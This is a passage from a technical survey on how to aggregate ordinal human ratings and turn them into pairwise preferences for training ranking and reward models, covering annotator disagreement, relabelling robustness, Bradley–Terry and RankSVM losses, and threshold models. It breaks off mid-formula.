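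Raters on a real panel can disagree so much that a benchmark has no winner. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarised the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three Bangla speakers rated every model's output for 290 sentences from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings. The annotators' mean ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, while the best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart. Every annotator rated every output, so leniency alone cannot have favoured any model, though it could easily have decided the ranking if a different person had rated each model.

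The annotators also disagreed about which models were better, and this was more damaging. A conventional analysis compares the differences between models with the random variation left over in individual ratings. By that standard the models clearly differed (F = 18.62), as did 19 of the 28 pairs of models. But this analysis treats the three annotators as the only people whose opinions matter. Drawing conclusions about Bangla speakers in general requires comparing the differences between models with how much annotators' preferences among the models vary (the system-by-rater interaction). The F value then falls to 0.59 (p = 0.76), and no pair of models differs significantly. With three annotators this second test can detect only large effects, so the models may still differ in quality, but these data don't show which is best.

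Dropping one annotator put Claude-3-Haiku first, and dropping another put it last. Much of the annotators' disagreement was about length. For each extra emoji, one annotator's ratings rose by 0.329 points, another's rose by 0.085, and the third's fell by 0.024. These three slopes average 0.13, and the first annotator accounts for more than four-fifths of that. The models' average output ranged from 2.58 to 4.95 emojis, so the average slope would produce a gap of about 0.31 points between the models with the shortest and longest outputs, close to the whole spread between the best and worst models. As with answers A and B, the panel's average seems to follow the annotator whose ratings changed most.

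Using rankings would not have fixed the benchmark, because the three annotators barely agreed on how to order the eight models. Kendall's tau between pairs of annotators was −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would need 27 annotators, and that with only three, no number of extra sentences would be enough. They assume that the models really differ, so even 27 may be too few. The three annotators were all university-educated and of similar age, and a more varied panel might disagree more.

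### Errors from treating levels as distances

Psychologists average ratings as routinely as machine-learning researchers do. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), Liddell and Kruschke surveyed three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, the agree–disagree scales common in questionnaires. Every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric model, which treats the levels as equally spaced numbers. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching notes, gives the number of articles as 68.

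Liddell and Kruschke show that metric models can find differences that do not exist, miss real ones, and even reverse the order of two means. They compare metric models with the ordered-probit model, which assumes that each rating depends on which thresholds a normally distributed latent score has passed. In one of their examples, the two models led to strongly opposite conclusions about which of two films people liked more, and the ordered-probit model fitted the ratings much better.

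Averaging ratings can rank two films in the opposite order from their average latent scores. Suppose viewers give a film 5 stars if their latent score is above 4.5, 4 stars if it is between 3.5 and 4.5, and so on down. Film P's latent scores average 4.6 with a standard deviation of 2, while film Q's average 4.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding up the shares of viewers above each threshold gives P a mean rating of 4.02 and Q one of 4.38. Everyone above 4.5 gives the same 5 stars, so P's keenest fans can't offset the viewers who disliked it.

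Liddell and Kruschke warn that no check within a metric analysis can reliably detect such errors. However, their own comparison treats the order of the latent means as correct, which depends on the assumption that latent scores are normally distributed. That assumption can be only partly tested with ratings on five levels.

In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) study the ranking of text-generating systems by average rating, a use closer to reward models. They prove that averaging can reverse a preference even if the annotator sees the steps between ratings as equal. Suppose an annotator judges quality as a number from 0 to 5 and rounds it up to a whole rating. System X writes two texts of quality 3.0, and system Y writes one of 2.1 and one of 3.1. X's average quality is higher, 3.0 against 2.6, but its ratings are 3 and 3 while Y's are 3 and 4, so Y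 gets the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3. Rounding can cause this reversal only if the systems' average quality differs by less than one level, which is common when a new system is a small improvement on an old one. Over many texts of varied quality, rounding should affect both systems about equally, so I don't expect it to cause many reversals in large evaluations.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also had ninety crowdworkers read stories by human writers and by four versions of GPT-3, an early large language model. The workers rated each story from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance that one writer was better than another. The researchers expected each version of GPT-3 to beat the next smaller one, and people to beat the smallest version and tie with the largest. The estimated chances matched all five expectations, and the average ratings matched two.

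The failures were milder than that score suggests. The average ratings put all four versions of GPT-3 in the expected order, but two of the gaps were too small to be statistically significant. The only result in the wrong direction was a preference for the largest model over people, significant at the 10% level, where a tie was expected based on an earlier study. The winning method also averages numbers from different annotators, since each estimate is a percentage. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for asking people to compare whole systems than against averaging itself.

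### The case for averaging anyway

In *Annotation models for crowdsourced ordinal data*, Raykar and Yu call averaging ordinal ratings incorrect because the difference between a 5 and a 3 may not match the difference between a 3 and a 1. They tested their own method only against majority voting, so their experiments don't show that it beats averaging.

The best-known reply comes from Geoff Norman, a specialist in medical education research. He argues that studies since the 1930s have consistently found parametric methods, such as t-tests, correlation and regression, to be robust, giving sound answers even when the data violate their assumptions. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, a guide for medical educators, finds his evidence from real and simulated data compelling, and reports that parametric tests are generally more robust than the rank-based alternatives. *Levels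 of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) adds that statistical analyses rarely assume a level of measurement. On this view, researchers should check the assumptions their analysis makes instead of following Stevens's list of permitted statistics.

This is a good answer to the charge that a t-test on ratings is invalid, but it doesn't settle what we can conclude about quality from a difference in means. Suppose a thousand people rated C and D in the same proportions as the three annotators did. A t-test would correctly find that D has the higher mean with the labels 1 to 5, and that C has the higher mean with the labels 1, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5.

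Economists have debated this problem in research on happiness, where surveys often ask people to choose between a few levels such as "very happy" and "not too happy". *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2014) argues that such answers can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average, even if everyone uses the scale in the same way. This is because happiness itself may be only ordinal, in which case any transformation that keeps people in the same order describes it equally well.

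Suppose a group's latent happiness X has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Replacing X with $e^{cX}$, for any positive c, keeps everyone in order, and the group's new mean is

$$e^{c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2}$$

As c grows, the σ² term outweighs the μ term, so the group with the larger spread eventually has the higher average. With the mirror-image transformation, $-e^{-cX}$, the group with the smaller spread eventually has the higher average. Unless the two groups have equal spreads, one of these transformations can reverse the order of their averages.

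Even when one group's reported answers dominate another's, its estimated mean happiness can be lower, because people who choose the same level can still differ in happiness. In one of Bond and Lang's examples, 20% of group A are very happy, 25% pretty happy and 55% not too happy, against 15%, 30% and 55% of group B. A dominates B in the answers. Yet if latent happiness is normal and both groups share the same thresholds, at 0 and 1, A's estimated mean is −0.18 and B's is −0.14. A's answers imply a wider spread, which puts more people far below the lower threshold. A difference between groups can therefore survive a relabelling of the levels but not a transformation of the latent scores.

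The published version of the paper, Bond and Lang (2019), examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results in all of them with transformations they consider plausible. It also tested the assumption that different groups translate happiness into answers by the same rule, and the tests consistently rejected it.

### How often plausible relabellings reverse a result

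Defenders of happiness scales say that this standard is too strict. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close the scales' steps are to equal, since a small departure may make no practical difference. Larroulet Philippi (2023), in *Well-Being Measurements and the Linearity Assumption*, accepts that nobody has justified the belief in equal steps, but holds that comparisons of averages may be justified without it.

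What people do after answering gives some evidence that the steps between ratings are nearly equal. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for up to 34 years to test whether satisfaction with a home, partner, job or health in one year predicted moving house, separating, changing jobs or going to hospital by the next. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted the outcome better than a set of economic and social variables, though often by a small margin. The chance of leaving also fell roughly linearly as satisfaction rose.

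We would expect a straight line if people space their answers evenly and act in proportion to their feelings. Unevenly spaced answers could also produce one if the link between feelings and actions happened to be uneven in a way that cancelled out the spacing. That coincidence would be surprising across four areas of life and three countries, so the finding supports roughly equal steps between answers, at least for judgements about one's own life.

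*How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) responded to Bond and Lang. Kaiser and Lepinteur have since measured the threat from such transformations in a large-scale study, and define the cost of a relabelling as the standard deviation of its steps divided by its largest possible value. The cost is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole range.

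To learn which costs are realistic, the researchers asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to place the levels on a line to show how far apart they had meant them to be. The average cost was between 0.15 and 0.20, and few people had a cost above 0.5. About 36% said they had intended equal steps. Most of the other methods the researchers tried gave somewhat lower averages.

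They then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. If any relabelling is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign. If relabellings can be no more extreme than people's are on average, the figure is about 25%, and it is close to zero among the main estimates that were originally statistically significant. This is the best evidence in favour of averaging, and it makes Bond and Lang's conclusion look too pessimistic for large surveys with clear results.

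Effect sizes were less robust to relabelling. In one example with 1.2 million American survey responses, the extra income needed to make up for being unemployed was about $226,000 a year with equal steps. It ranged from about $186,000 to $312,000 with relabellings that departed from equal steps by up to 0.2.

Target labels are less robust than the survey results, because each mean usually rests on a handful of ratings. For example, labels of 1, 2.2, 3.4, 4.1 and 5 put answer C ahead of answer D, with means of 3.4 and 3.37, at a cost of 0.12. The earlier relabelling that put C ahead had a cost of 0.5, which is more than almost anyone's scale use would justify. The lowest cost that reverses the order is about 0.11, well within the range that Kaiser and Lepinteur found to be normal. Their benchmark comes from an 11-point scale of life satisfaction, so it is only a rough guide to a five-point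 scale of helpfulness.

Unstable effect sizes also matter because a model that minimises squared error learns the distances between target labels as well as their order. With thousands of labels, random errors may largely cancel, but uneven steps between points on the rating scale distort every label in the same way if annotators share them.

### When a mean is safe

The order of two means is safest when the same annotators rated both items and none of them preferred the item with the lower mean. If X gets 4, 5 and 3 and Y gets 3, 4 and 3 from the same three people, X keeps the higher mean under any order-preserving relabelling of the scale, even a different one for each annotator. This rules out all three distortions, provided nobody's standards drifted between the two ratings. In such cases averaging gives the same order as ranking the items directly from these ratings, and it also keeps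 some information about distance.

When annotators disagree, the next step is to check whether one item dominates the other. If the same panel rated both items and X dominates Y, uneven steps that all annotators share cannot reverse the order of the means, but one annotator's wide scale still can. Recomputing the means without each annotator in turn is an easy way to check for this. Without annotator 1, B's mean is 3.5 and A's is 2.5. If neither item dominates, the smallest unevenness in the steps that would reverse the means shows how much their order depends on equal steps. If only a very uneven scale would reverse the order, it is probably sound.

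When different annotators rate different items, each item needs a larger panel of randomly assigned annotators so that lenient and strict ones balance out. Even then, the mean is a poor summary of an item whose ratings fall into two distinct groups.

On the operational view, a mean rating only has to predict the average a similar panel would give on the same scale, so uneven steps between ratings don't matter. The panel still has to be large enough that another like it would give similar averages, and the three annotators in the emoji benchmark were too few. If a developer then uses the predictions to choose the better of two answers, the choice relies on the order of the means, so uneven steps matter again.

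## Turning ratings into rankings and training on them

A model that learns to rank needs comparisons or rankings as training data, but many datasets contain only ratings. An annotator who gives one answer a 4 and another a 2 has in effect compared them, so researchers can turn ratings into pairwise comparisons and train a model on those.

### Asking for an order or deriving one

Yannakakis and colleagues distinguish two ways of getting an order. In a *first-order* approach, annotators compare or rank items directly. In a *second-order* approach, they give ratings, traces or category labels, and researchers derive an order from these. For example, Cao and colleagues used category labels to treat every sentence labelled happy as happier than every sentence with another label, though this doesn't rank the happy sentences against each other.

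Martínez, Yannakakis and Hallam recommend asking for ranks directly whenever possible in *Don't Classify Ratings of Affect; Rank them!* They expect this to improve the resulting models but did not test it. Researchers often derive an order from ratings because they have only ratings. Lotfian and Busso (2016) point out in *Practical Considerations on the Use of Preference Learning for Ranking Emotional Speech* that databases of emotional speech don't come with comparisons.

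A ranking derived from ratings keeps any ties, even if the annotator would have preferred one of the tied items after seeing them side by side.

Researchers who turn a trace into a ranking also have to choose which feature of the trace to rank by. Yannakakis and colleagues describe a study by Camilleri and colleagues in which players of three very different games traced their arousal (another word for activation) with a wheel that had no upper or lower limit. When the researchers ranked successive stretches of play by how steeply the trace rose, their models predicted arousal in a game left out of training significantly better than the baseline. When they ranked the same stretches by average level, the models did no better than the baseline. Both versions trained on rankings, so the difference came from ranking by change instead of level.

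### From ratings to pairs

The *ratings-to-ranking transformation* of Martínez and colleagues has four steps:

1. Take the ratings one annotator gave in one session, in the sequence in which they gave them. Never pair ratings from different annotators or sessions.
2. Pair each rating with those up to *w* places later. The number *w* is the memory window.
3. Drop every pair whose ratings are equal or differ by less than *d*, the minimum difference.
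4. In each remaining pair, record the item with the higher rating as preferred.

In their example, an annotator rates arousal in four clips as −0.1 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.0 for D. The table lists all six pairs.

| Pair | Places apart | Difference | Recorded if d = 0.1 | Recorded if d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0.4 | B over A | B over A |
| B, C | 1 | 0.1 | C over B | dropped |
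| C, D | 1 | 0.4 | C over D | C over D |
| A, C | 2 | 0.5 | C over A | C over A |
| B, D | 2 | 0.3 | B over D | B over D |
| A, D | 3 | 0.1 | D over A | dropped |

With a window of *w* = 1, only the first three rows count. A minimum difference of *d* = 0.1 then gives three pairs, and *d* = 0.3 gives two. With *w* = 3, the other rows count too, and *d* = 0.1 gives six pairs, which determine the full order C, B, D, A.

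The window limits the effect of drift in the annotator's standards. With *w* = 1, those standards only have to hold from one item to the next, but a session of eight ratings then yields at most 7 pairs instead of 28. The minimum difference is mainly for continuous traces, where a small change may be just a hand tremor. Because it depends on the size of the rating differences, it keeps more pairs from annotators who spread their ratings widely, but it can't reverse the order of any pair.

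### Pairing before pooling

Researchers can also average the ratings first and then derive pairs from the averages. This can give a different order than pairing within a session, because averaging compares numbers across annotators. For example, if a lenient annotator rates answers J and K, and a strict one rates K and L, comparing the averages for J and L means comparing a lenient rating with a strict one.

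| | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient annotator | 4 | 5 | |
| Strict annotator | | 2 | 3 |
| Mean | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |

The mean scores rank the items J, K, L. But the lenient annotator rated K above J and the strict one rated L above K, so their ratings together imply the reverse order, L, K, J. Pairs derived from the means would teach a model two preferences that contradict the annotators, J over K and K over L, and a third, J over L, that no annotator expressed.

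When the same people rate both items, turning each person's ratings into a pair before combining them limits the influence of anyone who uses a wide range of the scale. In the earlier example, three annotators gave answer A ratings of 5, 2 and 3 and answer B ratings of 1, 3 and 4. Averaging first produces one pair, with A over B. Pairing first produces one pair with A ahead and two with B ahead, which keeps the disagreement in the training data. The first annotator's four-point gap then counts no more than either of the others' one-point gaps.

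A technique called qualitative agreement applies the same idea to traces. As Yannakakis and colleagues explain, researchers cut each annotator's trace into segments, record whether the trace rose, fell or stayed level between every two segments, and keep the trends that most annotators agree on. Models trained on these trends ranked emotion more accurately. Parthasarathy and Busso extended the method to ratings of whole sentences in *Preference-Learning with Qualitative Agreement for Sentence Level Emotional Annotations*. The gain can be small. In sentence-level experiments from the same laboratory, the method raised Kendall's tau for arousal by about 0.01 at most over pairs derived from averages.

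### Ties, close calls and shared ratings

Martínez and colleagues drop tied pairs. Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAB*, a method for annotating emotion in recordings of games, keep them as a third outcome. Let *m* be the score a model gives to item *j* minus the score it gives to item *i*, and let σ be the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With thresholds at −1 and 1, the probabilities are

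$$P(j \text{ higher}) = \sigma(m - 1), \quad P(i \text{ higher}) = \sigma(-1 - m)$$

and the remainder is the probability of a tie. If the two scores are equal, a tie has a probability of 0.46 and each item has a 0.27 chance of being higher. If *j* leads by 2, the chance that it is rated higher is 0.73 and the chance of a tie is 0.22. Training on a tie therefore pulls the two scores together, whereas dropping the tie leaves the model free to separate them.

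This makes sense for a trace, where a tie means the annotator reported no change. It is riskier with a five-point scale, where a tie may only mean the scale was too coarse, as the HelpSteer2 preferences suggested.

Pairs of answers that are close in quality also tend to have less reliable labels. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, simulated annotators who become more accurate as the gap in quality widens. In one calculation, such annotators label 67.5% of random pairs correctly, or 84.3% if answers vary about three times as much in quality. In one experiment, the researchers took ten answers to each question and compared either the middle two in quality or the best and the worst. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to help at all.

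Dropping close pairs from the test data as well as the training data makes a model look better simply because the hard cases are gone. The model also gets no training on close calls, which it must get right when a developer uses it to choose between two good answers.

Pairs from one session aren't independent. Ten ratings make up to 45 pairs but contain only ten judgements, and one careless rating can corrupt nine of the pairs. An annotator with 20 ratings can contribute 190 pairs, while one with five ratings can contribute only 10, so the first has 19 times the influence after rating four times as many items. When there are no ties, weighting each pair by 1/(n − 1), where *n* is the annotator's number of ratings, makes influence proportional to the number of ratings. Researchers should also split the data into training and test sets before forming pairs, as Martínez and colleagues did, so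 that the same rating can't end up in both sets.

Annotators who gave only one rating, or gave every item the same rating, contribute no pairs. Martínez and colleagues note that emotion researchers usually collect at least two ratings from each annotator. But in a crowdsourced project where many people rate only one item each, the transformation could discard much of the data.

### Chosen and rejected answers

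Developers of language models often make the same conversion. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, contains four chatbot answers to each prompt. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To train the open chatbot Zephyr, developers took the answer with the highest mean score as "chosen" and drew the "rejected" answer at random from the other three. Suppose the scores for one prompt are:

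| | Instructions | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Answer 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Answer 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Answer 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |

Answer 1 is chosen, and a random draw picks the answer it is paired with. If the draw picks answer 2, the pair favours the less truthful answer because of a 0.25-point lead that depends on weighting the four qualities equally. If the draw picks answer 4, the lead is 2.5 points, but the label is the same. The conversion keeps only one of the six pairs that the four answers could form. If two answers tie for first place and the draw picks the one that wasn't chosen, the label is arbitrary. Requiring a minimum difference in score would remove such pairs.

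Discarding the numbers helps less in this conversion because one model gave all the scores. There are no lenient and strict annotators to reconcile, although the model's standards may still vary between prompts. The remaining errors are mostly in how the answers are ordered, and pairing preserves them. For example, if the model overrates long answers, it will favour them in the pairs too. Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers makes this worse, because the model is more likely to have overrated the winner than the others.

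### Learning a score from pairs

A model trained on pairs usually learns a scoring function *f*, which turns the features of one item into one number. During training, the same function scores both items in a pair, and the quantity that matters is the margin

$$m = f(x_P) - f(x_N)$$

where $x_P$ is the preferred item and $x_N$ the other. After training, the function can score any item alone, including items that nobody compared. Reward models depend on this. As Sun and colleagues explain, a public ranking of 130 chatbots drew on more than 1.7 million comparisons, enough to estimate a score for each chatbot directly. In reward-model data, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. The model can still learn because it picks up what the preferred answers have in common.

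The most common training objective is the *logistic pair loss*:

$$L = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with scores computed from features, and a neural network trained this way is often called a RankNet. The gradient shows how each pair changes the model's parameters θ:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = -\sigma(-m)\left(\frac{\partial f(x_P)}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial f(x_N)}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

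Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which raises the preferred item's score relative to the other's. The factor σ(−m) scales this update. It is 0.88 when the preferred item scores 2 lower than the other, 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.12 when the preferred item scores 2 higher.

Martínez and colleagues used a squared-margin loss instead:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - m)^2$$

The paper describes this loss as separating the two items as much as possible. That is true if the outputs lie between 0 and 1, because the margin, the difference between the two outputs, then can't exceed 1. With unbounded outputs, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises beyond it. If each item's score can be set independently and the data contain every pair once, the best score for each item is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of items. Three items in a consistent order get scores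 of 2/3, 0 and −2/3. The equal spacing comes from the loss and doesn't show how far apart the items really are.

A *ranking support vector machine*, or RankSVM, turns ranking into ordinary classification. If a recording with loudness 0.8 and pitch 0.3 is angrier than one with loudness 0.5 and pitch 0.6, the difference between their features is (0.3, −0.3). RankSVM is trained to find weights that make the weighted sum of every such difference positive. In this example, any weights work if the loudness weight is larger than the pitch weight. A common version minimizes the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. The hinge loss is 1 − m when the weighted sum m, called the margin, is below 1, and zero otherwise.

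| Margin | Logistic loss | Squared-margin loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong order) | 1.31 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 (equal scores) | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 (right order) | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (right order) | 0.05 | 2 | 0 |

### Learning from whole lists

The *Plackett–Luce model* treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an item is its share of the total of $e^{s}$ over the remaining items, where *s* is the latent score. For three items,

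$$P(i, j, k) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j} + e^{s_k}} \times \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + e^{s_k}}$$

If items *i*, *j* and *k* have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the order *i*, *j*, *k* is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. With only two items, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. To train a model, developers replace the latent scores with the outputs of *f* and minimise the negative logarithm of the probability.

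This reduces the double counting that pairs cause, because a ranking of ten items is treated as nine choices instead of 45 separate comparisons. It suits rankings that annotators gave directly. It is harder to apply to lists derived from ratings, because ten ratings on a five-point scale must include ties, which the basic model doesn't handle.

*RankList* (2025) extends RankNet's pairwise loss to whole lists. It is designed for tasks such as ordering speech by how positive it sounds, where the order matters in the middle of the list as well as at the top.

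### When only the order will be used

Sun and colleagues ask what a reward model has to get right if developers use it only to pick the best of several answers. Their condition, *order consistency*, is that for any two answers *a* and *b*,

$$(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b))\,(r(a) - r(b)) > 0$$

where *r* is the true quality and $\hat r$ the learned score. The learned score may stretch or squeeze the true one in any way that keeps the order. Generating 500 answers and keeping the one with the highest score gives the same result whether the scores are 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 300.

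True quality is never observed, so a model can only be trained to agree with annotators. Sun and colleagues prove that if annotators are accurate enough, a model that agrees closely with them also agrees closely with the true order, but the conditions are strict. One way to guarantee even about 75% accuracy is to have annotators who are wrong about 3% of the time on nearly all pairs and a model that matches them on 99.75%. The simulated annotators in the paper's experiments were wrong on 5% to 38% of pairs.

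The Bradley–Terry loss is one way to seek order consistency. The researchers also tried a simpler method. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict, from an answer alone, whether it won or lost its comparison, and used the classifier's confidence as the answer's score. They ran more than 12,000 experiments with six base language models, using existing reward models as simulated annotators. The classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Because the experiments used simulated annotators and selection from 500 answers, they don't show which method would work better with people.

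When training maximises the average reward, the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. Suppose one way of answering always earns 2, while another earns 0 or 3 with equal probability. Training would favour the first, which averages 2 against 1.5. Squaring the rewards keeps them in the same order but changes the averages to 4 and 4.5, so training would then favour the second.

Sun and colleagues also found that comparing answers to different questions trained better reward models than comparing answers to the same question, mainly because answers to different questions differ more in quality. Such comparisons could help put scores for different questions on a common scale. But the annotators were again simulated, and people may find it hard to say whether a good recipe is better than a good proof.

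### Tests against classification

Martínez and colleagues tested their transformation on three datasets against a common practice in emotion research, splitting ratings into a high and a low class and training a classifier. They used neural networks for both methods and scored each by the tau between the network's outputs and each annotator's original ratings on held-out data.

The first dataset was synthetic. A small network with random weights turned two features into a true intensity between 0 and 1 for each of 200 items. Twenty artificial annotators each added a personal bias between 0 and 0.3 to the true intensity, then rated ten items on a 10-point scale. In one version the scale's steps were equal, and in the other they shrank towards the ends. The researchers then tried nine memory windows and nine places to split the scale into classes.

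Most of the networks trained on pairs reached a tau of about 0.9. Classifiers exceeded 0.8 only when the scale was split near the middle, between 4 and 5 or between 5 and 6. The networks trained on pairs also came closer to the true function. The worst had a squared deviation of 0.013, compared with 0.036 for the best classifier. A window of 1, which gave the fewest pairs, did worst.

This test favoured pairs. Apart from the rounding to ten levels, the artificial annotators differed only in leniency, which pairing within each annotator removes. Their standards never drifted and they made no random errors. The trained networks also had the same structure as the network that generated the data.

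In the second dataset, 36 people each played eight versions of a video game called Maze-Ball. After each game, they rated anxiety, boredom, challenge, excitement, frustration, fun and relaxation on a five-point scale. The networks had to predict these ratings from ten features, such as average heart rate, skin conductance and the final score.

| | Trained on classes | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
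| Frustration and fun | Above 0.2 with some splits | Above 0.3 with most windows |
| Excitement | Below 0.2 | Lower than for frustration and fun, but mostly significant |
| Anxiety, boredom, challenge, relaxation | Low | Generally as low |

Training on pairs therefore helped with three of the seven states. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.3 means the model puts 65% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers chose each network's size by its score on the held-out data, which probably inflated the results for both methods.

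The third dataset, SAL, contained 739 one-second segments of speech from 16 videos. The team used the most consistent annotator's traces of arousal and valence. They tried twelve ways of forming classes and twelve of forming pairs. Neither method worked. No classifier had a tau above 0.1, and most networks trained on pairs did about as badly. The researchers suggest that the networks needed information about how the speech changed over time.

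The results support ranking over splitting ratings into two classes, especially since nobody knows beforehand where to split. They are much weaker evidence for ranking over averaging, because a two-class label discards far more information than a mean does. Tau also measures the order of every pair, including pairs within the same class, which the classifiers were never trained to tell apart.

Martínez and colleagues left regression, which predicts the rating itself, out of their comparison. They argued that including it would be irrelevant because numerical ratings are an ill-defined target. That is a reasonable concern about the two real datasets, but not about the synthetic one, where they knew the true function and measured each network's distance from it. Regression might have done well there, because each annotator's bias was unrelated to the features and could have averaged out.

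A later comparison with classifiers gave less consistent results. In *A Study on Affect Model Validity*, Melhart, Sfikas and colleagues (2018) predicted arousal ratings from heart rate and skin conductance in two datasets, DEAP and AMIGOS. They trained two versions each of RankSVM and an ordinary support vector classifier, and held out one participant from each dataset for the final comparison.

| Average tau | Classifiers | RankSVM |
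|---|---|---|
| DEAP | 0.14 and 0.15 | 0.17 and 0.19 |
| AMIGOS | 0.15 and 0.13 | 0.10 and 0.13 |

Melhart and colleagues conclude that ranking was consistently better, but on AMIGOS its average tau was no higher than the classifiers'. The differences are also too small to mean much with one test participant. Tau between two random orders has a standard deviation of 0.11 for 40 items, the number each participant rated in DEAP, and 0.19 for the 16 items in AMIGOS.

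### Tests against regression

Martínez and colleagues cite a 2001 comparison by Crammer and Singer, who found that a ranking method predicted exact ratings better than regression or classification on several synthetic datasets and a set of film ratings.

Studies of speech give more direct evidence on emotion. Yannakakis and colleagues describe experiments that derived pairs from traces of arousal and valence and compared RankSVM with regression and binary classification. The task was to find the recordings at the top and bottom of the range, and a selection counted as correct if the recording fell on the right side of the median. RankSVM improved performance by more than 10% over the other two methods, and its results levelled off after about 5,000 training pairs.

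This comparison comes closer to testing the case for ordinal methods, since regression learned from numbers and RankSVM from their order. But finding extreme recordings is a ranking task, and regression is trained partly to predict exact values that the test ignores. The pairs came from numerical traces, so the result supports training on order even when annotators supplied numbers.

Parthasarathy, Lotfian and Busso (2017) studied the same question with deep networks in *Ranking Emotional Attributes with Deep Neural Networks*. The advantage over regression isn't always large. In the laboratory's sentence-level experiments, networks trained on pairs reached a tau of about 0.27 when ranking the sentences with the highest arousal, compared with 0.26 for regression.

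In music, Yang and colleagues used ListNet, a method that learns from whole lists, to rank English and Chinese pop songs by emotion from their melody, timbre and rhythm. Yannakakis and colleagues report that it performed consistently well, depended less on careful tuning and was more efficient than support vector regression trained on ratings. Yang's team had collected both ratings and rankings of the songs, so the labels, as well as the training method, may have contributed to the better results.

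### Emotion models in 2026

Recent models often predict only whether an emotion rises or falls. *LaScA* (Pinitas and Maglogiannis, 2026) describes facial movements and sounds in words, converts the descriptions into numbers with a language model, and predicts changes in arousal and valence between successive windows of three or five seconds. On SEWA, a database of video chats, its best model predicted the direction of valence with 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for a model that used only the facial measurements and 82% for an existing face-recognition model.

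These figures can't show whether training on order helps, because every model in the comparison was trained on order. Pinitas and Maglogiannis also derived their pairs from the average of several annotators' traces, so differences in how people use the scale could have affected the order. They kept a pair only if the average changed by more than 10% or 20% of its current value. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 passes this filter but a rise from 0.80 to 0.87 doesn't, so the choice of pairs depends on where the scale's zero is. Raising the threshold from 10% to 20% increased the best model's accuracy from 72% to 83%, but it removed the smallest changes from the test.

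PREFAB includes a better-controlled comparison. The system is meant to spare players from tracing their arousal through a whole recording of their game. It predicts where arousal turns up or down, has players annotate only those parts and fills in the rest. In a study with 25 participants, it reduced mental and physical effort and increased confidence when players could preview each clip, but offered little benefit without previews. The clips covered about 68% of the recording on average, so previewing and annotating them could take longer than annotating the whole recording.

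Before that study, Moon and colleagues compared their ordinal model with a regression model on recordings of nine games from more than 120 players. The two networks had the same architecture and settings, but the ordinal model was trained to predict whether arousal rose, fell or stayed the same from one second to the next, while the regression model was trained to predict its value. In all nine games, the regions the ordinal model picked out overlapped better with the true turning points. The regression model reacted to small variations in its input and predicted turning points where arousal was flat.

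Only the training objective changed, so this is good evidence that learning order can beat learning values for this task. But the ordinal model also learned directly about change, which defines turning points. Comparing it with a regression model trained to predict the size of each rise or fall would have shown how much of the gain came from discarding distances and how much from learning about change.

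## Models that keep the rating levels without assuming equal steps

A *threshold model* is another alternative to averaging, besides training on order alone. It keeps every rating but treats it as the annotator's report of which thresholds an item's latent score passed. On a five-point scale, each annotator has four thresholds, and a rating of 4 means that the item seemed to lie between the third and the fourth. The thresholds can be any distance apart, so the model doesn't assume equal steps, and they can differ between annotators.

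Suppose two annotators rate an item with a latent score of 0.5.

| | Thresholds | Rating | What the rating implies about the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 4 | Between 0 and 1 |
| Annotator 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Between 0 and 1 |

The two annotators agree completely about the item, although their mean rating of 3 makes it look as if one liked it and the other didn't. A 3 would be wrong for both of them, because annotator 1 uses it for scores between −1 and 0 and annotator 2 uses it for scores between 1 and 2.

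### Fitting scores and thresholds together

Real annotators waver, so threshold models add noise. The best-known version is the cumulative logit model, also called the proportional odds model, from McCullagh (1980), in *Regression Models for Ordinal Data*:

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \sigma(\tau_k - s)$$

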